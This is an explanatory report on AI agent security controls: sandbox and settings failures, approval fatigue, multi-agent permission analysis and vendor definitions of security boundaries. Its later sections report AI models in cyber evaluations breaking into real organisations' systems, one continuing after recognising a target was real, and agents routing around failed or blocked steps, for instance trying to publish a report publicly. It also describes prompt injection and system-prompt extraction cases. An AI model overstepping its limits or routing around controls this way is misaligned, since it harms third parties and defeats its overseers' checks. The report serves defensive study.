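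If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to validate them. This exception is probably the weakest part of the rule. In a study that Anthropic published with its auto mode results, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic estimated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions, which still lets about one in nine through. Meta also says that a design that follows the rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

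#### Willison's objection

In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of changes to state and called the rule the best practical advice available. But he noticed a problem with Meta's diagram, which originally labelled each pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C can follow a stranger's instructions and change things, so it could do harm even without access to private data.

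Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B should therefore be able to change only things that don't matter much, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but much then depends on what a developer counts as sensitive. The accountant might not consider her shared document sensitive, because clients can already read all of it. But if it contains the firm's bank details, a planted instruction could change them and send a client's payment to a thief. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the document belongs in B.

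Meta says the rule isn't enough to prevent an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misleading answers, and that developers still need least privilege. The rule applies to one agent in one session, so it can miss a route through several agents.

### Permissions spread across several agents

The accountant's firm might use two assistants. The first reads client files and writes notes in an office folder, but it can't contact outsiders. The second reads the folder and the firm's incoming mail and can send email, but it can't open client files. A list of permissions would show both restrictions, yet private information can still leave the firm if the first assistant copies it into a note and the second emails it.

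An administrator applying the Rule of Two would catch this if they classed the notes as private data, because the second assistant would then have all three properties. They could easily miss it if they looked only at the original files.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a systematic way to look for such combinations. Least privilege covers what one program can access, and Parisel's "least autonomy" also covers the agents that program can influence. The method starts by charting the organisation as a tree, with the company at the top, then its divisions and departments, and individual files and systems at the bottom.

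The first step is to measure how far apart two actions are. Parisel calls this distance the blast radius:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top. With F at 1.75, the distance between an action in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Engineering and Legal share only the whole company, so the distance between their actions is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

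The second step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another when two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something the second can read, or the two must be able to message each other. The largest distance between the actions involved must also reach a threshold the organisation has chosen. Parisel treats messaging as two-way even when one agent only gives orders, because the reply could contain a planted instruction.

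Each agent's "effective autonomy" then includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. A system passes if it meets three requirements:

1. No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a set limit.
2. The organisation has explicitly permitted every arrow.
3. No two agents form a risky combination.

A combination is risky if an agent can influence another agent whose access it approves, or one that approves its access. It is also risky if an agent's influence connects parts of the organisation that are supposed to stay separate.

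Parisel applied the method to an invented company with ten agents. In five pairings, one agent could pass something to another through a shared resource, and four of these met the threshold and became arrows. Two agents exceeded the individual limit, and two other pairs failed only because of how their permissions combined.

In one of these pairs, the first agent submitted evidence for a review, and the second read it and decided whether to release something to the first. Both agents were well within the individual limit, but the first could influence the decision on its own request. In the other pair, one agent could approve the release of a document to a second agent and could also influence that second agent. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately would have found nothing wrong with any of the four.

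Parisel designed the example to contain these cases, and it shows that the calculation can distinguish them. It doesn't show how often such combinations occur in real companies or how many false alarms the method would produce. Parisel describes a positive result as a reason for review, not as proof that data has moved or that an attack would work.

The method avoids the difficulty Harrison and colleagues identified because it analyses a fixed list of agents and permissions. For n agents with at most m actions each, measuring the influence between them takes at most n(n − 1)m² comparisons. A company with 100 agents and 50 actions each would need about 25 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer. The company would have to repeat the analysis whenever its permissions, resources or approval processes changed.

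Someone also has to supply an accurate chart, a sensitivity rating for each resource, and a list of who approves what. The model doesn't represent time, so it can't show whether an agent would lose one permission before gaining another. Reading a file and deleting it also have the same position in the tree, so the distance between them is zero.

The threshold could cause a problem in a small office. Parisel's method dropped one of the five pairings because its resources were all in the same department, and left it to ordinary access controls. The accountant's client files, notes folder and mailbox would probably be just as close together, so the method might drop the arrow between her two assistants for falling below the threshold. With only two assistants, she would do better to trace every shared folder and message by hand.

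## How do these controls lapse when nobody is attacking them?

Suppose the administrator has closed every route he could find from the accountant's private files to an outsider. A file can still get out without any attack if one of the controls isn't running, or if someone switched it off for a good reason and forgot to turn it back on. Nobody is likely to notice, because the assistant works at least as well without the control.

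### Controls that fail open

A control fails open if it lets everything through when it isn't working, and fails closed if it lets nothing through. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. On Linux it needs two extra packages, and if either is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, according to Anthropic. The same happens on a computer that can't support it.

An administrator could therefore copy one settings file to ten office computers and have a working sandbox on only eight, even though the setting is "on" in all ten. An older version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* said that Claude Code shows a warning when the sandbox isn't working. The documentation no longer mentions this warning, so the administrator shouldn't count on employees seeing one and reporting it.

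The failIfUnavailable setting makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox can't start. Anthropic suggests it for organisations that require the sandbox as a security measure. It also prevents Claude Code from starting on ordinary Windows installations, so a firm with mixed computers has to apply it selectively or move its Windows users into the Linux environment that Windows can host. By default, Claude Code runs without the sandbox if it can't start, presumably so that a new user with a missing package can still work.

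To check that the sandbox works on a computer, the administrator can ask the model to run a harmless command that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file outside the permitted folders. Typing the same command directly into Claude Code usually wouldn't test the sandbox, because commands that users type normally run outside it.

An attempt to strengthen a control can also remove it. An administrator who wants to inspect web traffic can replace the sandbox's proxy with a custom one, but Claude Code's lists of allowed and denied sites then stop applying to traffic that goes through it. If the new proxy only records traffic, commands can reach any site.

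### Settings that don't load

Organisations can deliver managed settings from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software, or as a file on each computer. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, different faults in these settings have different outcomes.

| Fault | What Claude Code does | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The settings file is missing or in the wrong folder | Runs without it | Open |
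| The file isn't in the required format | Refuses to start | Closed |
| The operating system denies access to the file, and no other managed settings exist | Starts without the policy and records the failure | Open |
| The disk returns an error, and no other managed settings exist | Exits | Closed |
| The setting that turns on the sandbox has an unreadable value | Treats the sandbox as on | Closed |
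| The failIfUnavailable setting has an unreadable value | Ignores the setting | Open |
| The list of denied sites contains an invalid entry | Also withholds the administrator's list of allowed sites | Closed |

The failIfUnavailable setting is meant to make the sandbox fail closed. If the setting's value is unreadable, however, it fails open, because Anthropic doesn't want one mistake in it to stop Claude Code on every computer in an organisation.

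Some of these controls have only recently begun to fail closed. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the administrator's sandbox settings could make Claude Code drop nearly all of them, including the one that turned the sandbox on, so a typo in a minor option could have left a whole office without a sandbox.

Claude Code can also ignore valid settings. If an organisation delivers settings in more than one way, the program by default uses the highest-ranked source that sets anything and skips most of what the others contain. Suppose the accountant's administrator has put a file of rules on every computer, and a colleague later sets one unrelated option in Anthropic's online console. The console ranks higher, so most of the file stops applying. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status screen lists the skipped sources.

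Settings may not reach every product either. Cowork runs on Claude Code but never fetches Claude Code's settings from the console. An organisation that sets its rules only in the console could test them in the terminal and find that they work, while its employees use Cowork without them.

### Who can switch a capability back on

Some controls have an off switch for the person they protect. A personal ChatGPT user can turn off Lockdown Mode for one chat, for example. In Claude Code, several people can give the same setting different values, and Anthropic ranks the places where they can do so:

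1. the organisation's managed settings
2. options that the user gives when starting the program
3. the user's own settings for one project
4. the settings that a project shares with everyone who works on it
5. the user's personal settings for all projects.

A project's shared settings override the user's general ones. This is reasonable for preferences, such as whether to show tips, but it also lets a downloaded project undo a precaution the user has set. To reduce this risk, according to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a project's deny rules at once but doesn't apply its allow rules until the user has seen them in a dialog and chosen to trust the folder.

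Scripted runs never show that dialog. Anthropic warns that a project's settings can turn hooks back on after a user has turned them off in her personal settings. Because Claude Code runs hooks automatically, she should turn them off before a scripted run in an unfamiliar project, using a startup option that overrides the project's settings.

#### Why a developer can widen a list

If a setting has a single value, the administrator's choice replaces the developer's, so a developer can't turn the sandbox off if the administrator has turned it on.

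Claude Code combines lists instead of replacing them. Let A₁ and D₁ be the administrator's lists of allowed and denied sites, and A₂ and D₂ the developer's. The lists in force are

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ and D = D₁ ∪ D₂

The developer can add to the lists of allowed and denied sites but can't remove the administrator's entries. Denied sites stay blocked even if they are also on the allowed list, so the developer can't reopen a site that the administrator has denied. But if the administrator was relying on the allowed list to block every site not on it, the developer can open one of those sites by adding it to the list.

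Combining lists lets people add the sites their work requires without asking the administrator each time. Organisations that don't want this can use locks Anthropic provides to limit some lists to the administrator's entries, including allowed sites, readable folders and permission rules. The list of programs that run outside the sandbox has no such lock, so a developer can add a program to it even where the organisation requires the sandbox.

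Someone with administrator rights on her own computer can edit the managed settings file, although device-management software can restore it on a schedule. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict other AI tools she installs.

#### Extensions that approve calls

A hook's approval never overrides a deny rule. A mod's decision comes after the hooks have run, and its approval can override both a deny rule and a hook that blocked the call if the computer has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

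Whether a user's deny rules can be overridden by a mod may depend on which login the session uses. Suppose an employee's company has a Team plan but no managed settings. When she uses her company login, no mod she has installed can override her deny rules, unless the company has chosen otherwise. If she starts a session with an API key instead, perhaps because a script needs one, the same mod can approve calls that her rules deny, even if her company login is still stored on the computer.

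#### Agents that can edit their own settings

An agent that can edit the file containing its approval rules may be able to remove the need for approval. If a setting keeps making a task fail, changing that setting is an ordinary fix, and the agent need not intend to escape anything.

This is why the sandbox protects Claude Code's settings files. Anthropic notes that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that would run outside the sandbox. The protection also covers files that other programs run automatically, such as shell startup scripts, and an allow rule can't override it.

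Claude Code's built-in editing tool runs outside the sandbox, so permission checks have to protect the settings from it. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code also skips the prompt for changes to its own configuration folder. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, but by its own count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in it.

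### Exceptions made for convenience

When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to run it again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, and in the mode that skips prompts, the command runs. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could allow these retries even if the user had forbidden them.

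A saved approval can cover more than the user expected. An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. Suppose an employee clicks "don't ask again" for a program that runs tests, while the sandbox blocks it from her other files and most of the internet. If the program later fails because of those limits, the model can run it again without them and without prompting her. An organisation can turn off these retries, but users then need another way to run any program that doesn't work in the sandbox.

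When a program is incompatible with the sandbox, as Anthropic says Docker is, users usually exclude it. An excluded program runs with the user's full access. Excluding a script inside the working folder is especially risky because the model can edit the script before running it. If one line contains several commands, Claude Code lets it run outside the sandbox only if all of them match the exclusion list.

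### Prompts that people stop reading

Many of these exceptions depend on a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse when a prompt seems to call for a real decision.

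In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table compares the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
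| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had blocked every command that either the classifier or a tester caught, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. A person is therefore a weaker second check than the overall rate suggests, probably because the commands a classifier misses tend to look harmless to people too.

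Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. The accountant might be more careful with her clients' files. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the setting was equally artificial from beginning to end.

Anthropic separately compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally choose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

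Some people respond to frequent prompts by removing them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and that another 43% allowed programs that run scripts in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first, because the model can write a script to do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches modes.

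### Test environments that were open to the internet

An organisation and its contractor can both believe a network block is in place when it isn't. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, supplied some of the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models in these exercises had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

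Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The incidents began in April, and Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The incidents occurred in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

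| Model | What happened | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems and led to a security company's infrastructure | Considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
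| An internal research model | It couldn't reach its fictional target, searched about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The false statement about internet access made the missing block more dangerous, because models told they were offline had a reason to treat every system they reached as part of the exercise. If the models had been told nothing about the network, or had been given a list of permitted targets, their own judgement might have provided some protection. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if they had been told clearly which systems were in scope.

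Other safeguards were missing because everyone relied on the isolation. Anthropic had turned off its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models could do without them, which was safe only if the environment was closed. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, could have revealed the mistake sooner. The affected organisations didn't raise the alarm either, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the activity.

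Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of internet access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic later announced changes to containment, monitoring and the models, along with new rules for outside testers, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. A later statement, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, still blamed operational security but added two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

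The revised explanation fits the evidence better. A missing network block explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online.

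Anthropic said in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise that can't be solved within the permitted systems, which can show whether a model gives up or looks elsewhere.

### Agents that keep trying

*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September 2026.

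An agent with no hostile aim can still act like an attacker by trying another route when one fails. It may do this after an ordinary fault, even if no control has refused anything. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and the upload failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which would have leaked it, but auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

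An attacker wants the effect the control is meant to prevent and can design an attack around the control. A persistent agent is usually trying to do something harmless, such as deliver a report, and tries the obvious alternatives first. A simple rule covering those alternatives may stop the agent even if an attacker could bypass it. But the agent needs no planted instruction, already has its user's permissions, and may have dozens of steps fail in a day.

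Auto mode limits this persistence by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. An agent could still get a dangerous action through before reaching the limit. If the attempts were independent and each had the same 11% chance of passing as the commands in the tester study, at least one of three would pass about 30% of the time. Once manual approval resumes, the person approving actions may have stopped reading the prompts.

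A persistent agent will often accept a permitted way to finish the job. The accountant could give her assistant a folder for finished summaries and tell it to leave them there whenever it can't send them. This would remove most of its reason to look for another route to the client, but it wouldn't protect against a planted instruction to send the file to a stranger.

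## When does a product setting count as an enforced security boundary?

A test can show the accountant's administrator that a control worked on the day he tried it, but not whether the maker intends the control to withstand someone trying to get past it, or what the maker will do if somebody succeeds. Microsoft answers both questions for Windows in a public document that explains how its staff decide which reported weaknesses to fix.

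### Microsoft's servicing criteria

Microsoft first published its servicing criteria for Windows in 2018 and last revised them in May 2026. "Servicing" means fixing a product that customers already have, usually through the monthly security update. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between code and data with different levels of trust, such as the one between the kernel and ordinary programs.

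When someone reports a weakness, Microsoft's staff ask two questions:

1. Does the weakness defeat the purpose of a security boundary or a security feature?
2. Is it severe enough to justify a fix?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance where this is "commercially reasonable". If either is no, by default it only considers the problem for a later version of Windows.

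Microsoft names ten security boundaries and gives each a goal. One goal is that no user can read or change another user's data without authorisation, and another sets the same limit between neighbouring virtual machines. No other part of Windows is a boundary unless Microsoft has explicitly named it as one.

The document also lists things that people often mistake for boundaries. Windows Server Containers keep programs apart but share one kernel, so Microsoft tells customers to use a more strongly isolated container type if their programs might attack each other. The line between an administrator and the kernel isn't a boundary either, because an administrator can already turn off security features and uninstall updates.

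The accountant's assistant runs as an ordinary program in her own user account, so none of the ten boundaries separates it from her files. If she logs in as an administrator, the kernel boundary doesn't restrict it either. For a Windows boundary to protect her files, her administrator would have to set one up, for example by running the assistant in a separate account or a virtual machine.

### AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control

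Microsoft also divides its protective features into two groups. It expects a security feature to have no built-in limitation that would stop it achieving its goal, and it intends to fix bypasses. A defence-in-depth feature makes an attack harder but may have such limitations, and Microsoft doesn't fix bypasses by default. Windows has two features that restrict which programs may run, one in each group.

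| | AppLocker | Windows Defender Application Control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent unauthorised applications from running | Let only code that conforms to the device's policy run |
| Group | Defence in depth | Security feature |
| Does Microsoft intend to fix bypasses? | No | Yes, if they are severe enough |
| Bypasses that Microsoft excludes | All, by default | Those that use a permitted program or need administrator rights |

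The two goals sound almost the same, and an administrator who saw both on a settings page would have little reason to expect different treatment. Microsoft also recommends AppLocker for blocking the consumer Copilot app, but if an employee found a way to launch the app despite an AppLocker rule, Microsoft has not committed to fixing the bypass. An office that just wants one fewer AI app on its computers can accept this, but one with a legal duty to keep client data out of the app needs an additional control.

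If a Windows Defender Application Control policy permits a program that can run other code, an AI agent may be able to use that program to do what a blocked program would have done. By Microsoft's criteria, the control would not have failed, because the policy allowed that program to run. Microsoft's promise to repair covers the control's stated goal, which is about which programs run, but the accountant is concerned about an effect, whichever program produces it.

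Microsoft argues that bypassing a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk on its own, because an attacker must also break a security boundary or trick a person to get in. That reasoning applies better to malware than to an AI agent the accountant installed herself, which already runs on her computer with her permissions.

Under the criteria, Microsoft also won't service a defence-in-depth feature by default if the feature relies on something that Microsoft doesn't service. An administrator can apply the same reasoning to an AI product. If a sandbox's settings are in a file that the agent can edit, the sandbox is no stronger than the protection on that file.

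### The 2007 dispute over User Account Control

Microsoft had to defend this way of thinking in February 2007, soon after releasing Windows Vista. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which runs most programs with limited rights, even when the user is an administrator, and asks the user for consent when a program needs more rights. Vista also assigned every process an integrity level (low, medium, high or system) and stopped processes from changing anything above their own level.

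The Invisible Things' *UAC* (2007), a blog post by the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska, called UAC the most important security mechanism in Vista but described its flaws. On her computer, a program running at the low integrity level could control a command window she had opened as administrator. Vista also required installers to run as administrator, so even the installer for a free Tetris game could load code into the kernel.

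Rutkowska's third complaint is the closest to the accountant's problem. By default, the integrity levels restricted changes but not reading, so an attacker who took over the web browser could copy all the user's documents. Microsoft had designed the levels this way, and Rutkowska suspected that the company cared most about malware that installs itself permanently, since that is what antivirus companies count.

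Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, set out the company's position the same month in *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*. He described a security boundary as "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorises it. If someone crosses this boundary without authorisation, Windows has a bug. Such a boundary separates user accounts from one another.

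Russinovich explained that UAC does not create a security boundary because Microsoft had left openings for convenience and compatibility with older software. For example, when an administrator approves a program's request for more rights, that program still runs in the same account as her other programs, which can change files it relies on and so influence what it does. He concluded that possible attacks on UAC, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs".

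According to Russinovich, UAC was meant to get everyone working with limited rights and to make developers write software on that assumption. It could do this even if attackers could get round it. Anyone who wanted a real boundary could use a separate account for risky work, though this was less convenient.

Softpedia's *Windows Vista Security Model A Big Joke* quotes Rutkowska's complaint that Microsoft had promoted UAC as a "flagship security technology" but now said it wasn't one. According to a summary from that month in Information Security News, she also called UAC a step in the right direction, but said Microsoft shouldn't dismiss its weaknesses so easily.

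Her complaint had some basis in Microsoft's own words. Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista* describes UAC as a response to the need for something "resilient to attack". Russinovich later said, in remarks reported by Softpedia's *Microsoft Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features No Guarantees for Users*, that even some Microsoft security staff believed the company was making guarantees about such features. Customers could hardly have been expected to understand the distinction better than those staff did.

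Russinovich also observed that people had some success running programs with limited rights on the previous version of Windows, but only because too few did so for malware authors to bother writing an escape. In September 2007, he said the same of other companies' web browser sandboxes, which he thought were secure because they had few users. A sandbox for a new AI agent may benefit in the same way, so a lack of known escapes is weak evidence of security until many people have a reason to look for one.

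### What makers of AI products say about their own controls

Some makers of AI agents now state which of their controls they don't regard as boundaries. Docker's software for running AI agents, described in *Permissions*, has a "restricted" mode for unattended sessions. The software labels each proposed tool call as safe, destructive or unknown. In restricted mode, it runs the safe calls and refuses the rest without asking anyone, unless a separate rule, such as one the user has written, overrides this.

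A control can fail closed, refusing anything it doesn't recognise, and still not be a security boundary. Ordinary software applies Docker's permissions this way, but Docker calls them defence in depth, "not a security boundary", and directs users who need isolation to a separate sandbox mode. Docker enforces the permissions "client-side", meaning in software on the user's side, and advises against relying on them to contain an untrusted agent.

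Zed is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Zed's *Sandboxing* describes the ambitious goal of making the agent's sandbox "totally unbreakable" even if a motivated attacker controls every file in the user's project. Zed says it doesn't assume the agent is mostly well-meaning but sometimes careless. Few product pages describe the adversary this precisely, and this description gives an administrator something definite to test.

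Zed's sandbox covers only the agent's tools for running commands and fetching web pages. Zed warns that the agent could change project files that the editor or the user later runs outside the sandbox, so it describes the sandbox as one layer of defence in depth. On Linux, if a required component is missing, Zed may run a command without the sandbox and put a warning in the tool's output.

Zed's account of its Windows version shows how a careful developer can describe an uncertain guarantee. If a project is on the Windows drive, a sandboxed command might be able to write outside the folders the user approved. Zed's developers tried to exploit this and couldn't, because of how Windows behaved. But they found no documented guarantee that every version of Windows will behave that way, so they don't offer the same guarantee for projects on that drive.

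Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" and tells users to review its limits before relying on it "as a hard security control". For example, sandboxed commands inherit any credentials stored in Claude Code's environment variables unless the user removes them. Anthropic also says that an option that lets the sandbox run inside some containers "considerably weakens security".

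GitHub names a boundary for its Copilot coding agent, which works in an environment limited to one repository, the folder of code for a project. GitHub says in the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, that it wants reports in which the agent reaches something outside that repository or makes changes that skip a required review. A report that only shows a planted instruction influencing Copilot's output doesn't qualify.

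The same rules exclude some things that users might take for controls. GitHub's MCP server labels certain tools "read-only", but GitHub describes these labels as advisory and "not an authorization control we enforce". The user's token is what limits the server. If a user approves a harmful change, GitHub treats it as her own decision, even if a planted instruction prompted the suggestion. This relies heavily on approval, even though people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them closely. However, bounty rules determine only who gets paid, and GitHub may well fix flaws that don't earn a bounty.

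### How Microsoft grades prompt injection

Microsoft has a separate severity guide for AI systems. It grades a prompt injection by what the attacker achieved against another person, not by how cleverly the attacker wrote the text or how completely the model obeyed.

Microsoft rates a flaw as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on her behalf without her doing anything. If she has to take part, for instance by clicking a link, the rating is "important", one level lower. Microsoft's guide lists influencing the model's output separately. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt (its developer's standing instructions) doesn't count as a vulnerability.

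Suppose that while the accountant is at lunch, a stranger's attachment leads her AI assistant to send the stranger a client's file. If Microsoft made the assistant, this would match the description of a critical flaw. If the attachment only made a summary misleading, the model would still have followed the planted instruction, but no data would have reached the stranger.

Microsoft has fixed flaws that fit the more serious descriptions. EchoLeak let an outsider get private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything, and Microsoft lists it as fixed under an entry in the public register of known flaws. Microsoft also fixed a flaw, reported in January 2026 in TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users*, that could leak information users had shared with Copilot after they clicked one link.

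This approach accepts that attackers will sometimes influence a model, and puts the boundary where one user's data or authority passes to someone else. A vendor can defend that boundary with ordinary software. If every successful influence counted as a flaw, vendors would have flaws they couldn't fix, because they can't yet make a model ignore every planted instruction.

The prompt injection ratings are written for cases with an attacker and a victim, which is a drawback for the accountant. There is no attacker if the model emails one client's invoice to another by mistake. An employee might also persuade Copilot to use a feature his employer has forbidden but reach only his own data, so no other user is harmed. Either incident could breach the accountant's obligations to clients without being a vulnerability she can report.

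### Three views of what makes a boundary

#### A promise to repair

In Microsoft's view, a boundary is a separation that the vendor has promised to defend. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* explains that every product comes with assumptions about its use and promises about its security. A weakness that breaks one of those promises is a vulnerability, but one that the designers chose is not, so bypassing UAC's consent prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability.

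An example in the same article shows that a product with a vulnerability can be harder to break by trying keys one by one than a product without one. A product that encrypts data with a 40-bit key by design has no vulnerability, even though the key is too short for some purposes. If a product is designed to use a 256-bit key and a bug discards half the bits, that bug is a vulnerability. The faulty product still has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, compared with 2⁴⁰ for the other, so an attacker would need up to 2⁸⁸ times as many attempts.

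This view lets a customer look up the promise and know what should happen when the control fails, but it leaves the vendor to decide what to promise. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. He would prefer that a company commit to a boundary as soon as it draws one, and abandon it publicly if it proves no good. He says Microsoft gave up on UAC as a boundary before Vista was released, after an internal team showed that nobody could defend it.

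#### The reference monitor's requirements

An engineer might say that a boundary is any mechanism that meets Anderson's three requirements (tamper-proof, always operating and small enough to analyse completely). On this view, the vendor's claims or disclaimers don't affect whether a mechanism is a boundary.

Taken literally, though, the three requirements would rule out almost every boundary. The Windows kernel is much too large for anyone to analyse completely, and most of Microsoft's ten boundaries depend on it. The requirements are more useful for comparing controls than for deciding which ones count as boundaries. An instruction to a model meets none of them, while a good operating-system sandbox comes close to meeting two.

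#### What customers were led to rely on

Rutkowska's complaint about UAC suggests another answer, which is that a boundary is whatever a vendor has reasonably led its customers to treat as one. People choose products by the names of settings and the claims on sales pages, and few read servicing criteria. If a company sells "isolation", it seems fair to hold it to the ordinary meaning of the word.

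However, this view can't help anyone predict whether a control will hold, because customers' beliefs don't stop attackers. It is about who should bear the blame and the cost if the control fails. It also depends on what a reasonable customer would have understood, and an experienced administrator and an accountant might read the same sentence differently.

### AgentCore's Sandbox mode

The three views differ on whether the Sandbox mode of AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter counted as an enforced security boundary when it let data out through DNS lookups. AWS fixed this in November 2025, withdrew the fix and changed the documentation instead, then closed the route in April 2026.

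If a boundary is what the vendor commits to fixing, Sandbox mode seemed to be one in November, stopped being one when AWS chose to rewrite the documentation, and became one again in April. The mechanism was the same for most of that time. A customer who asked in January whether the mode was a boundary would have learned what AWS intended at the time, which changed within months.

By the reference monitor's requirements, the sandbox setting did not count as an enforced boundary until April, because one kind of traffic escaped the check, regardless of what AWS wrote. This seems the more useful answer for someone deciding whether to put private data in the sandbox.

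The third view fits the company's advertising best. According to BeyondTrust, AWS had advertised complete isolation, and customers weren't careless to believe it. The new wording gave later customers fair warning, but it did little for those who already relied on the old promise unless they reread the page.

Correcting a false description is still better than keeping it, but it leaves customers to notice the change and find another control, and the data stays exposed until they do.

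### The Copilot reports of January 2026

In the Copilot dispute, Microsoft's published criteria supported its position. According to the security company TecnetOne, an engineer named John Russell said he had found four problems in Microsoft Copilot. Direct and indirect prompt injection could each make it reveal its system prompt, a user could get a restricted type of file past the upload filter by converting it to another form, and a user could run commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

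Microsoft didn't accept any of them as vulnerabilities. According to Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese report on the dispute, when the company rules such findings out of scope, it is usually because nobody has crossed a security boundary, the effect stays inside the reporter's own environment, or the information revealed isn't sensitive enough.

That decision follows from Microsoft's severity guide. The guide excludes system prompts, and neither account of the dispute mentions Russell reaching another user's data. Running commands in an isolated environment isn't an escape from it. Someone who reached another customer's files from that environment would have a much stronger case.

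The upload filter is harder to dismiss because it is supposed to keep certain files out. According to Russell it doesn't, so it fails the requirement to check every attempt. Some researchers quoted by Mynavi News attribute this to poor input checking, which they consider different from a limitation of AI. Russell made a similar point, saying that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. That comparison suggests Microsoft could build a better filter, but it doesn't make the existing one a boundary.

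If Microsoft had said the filter keeps dangerous files away from Copilot, an administrator who relied on it for that would have reason to complain. Neither account quotes such a promise, so administrators should treat the filter as a way to stop mistaken uploads.

TecnetOne reports that OWASP doesn't consider revealing a system prompt a vulnerability in itself, but does consider it serious if the prompt contains sensitive data or if a developer relies on the prompt to enforce security rules. The accountant should therefore keep passwords and client names out of her assistant's standing instructions.

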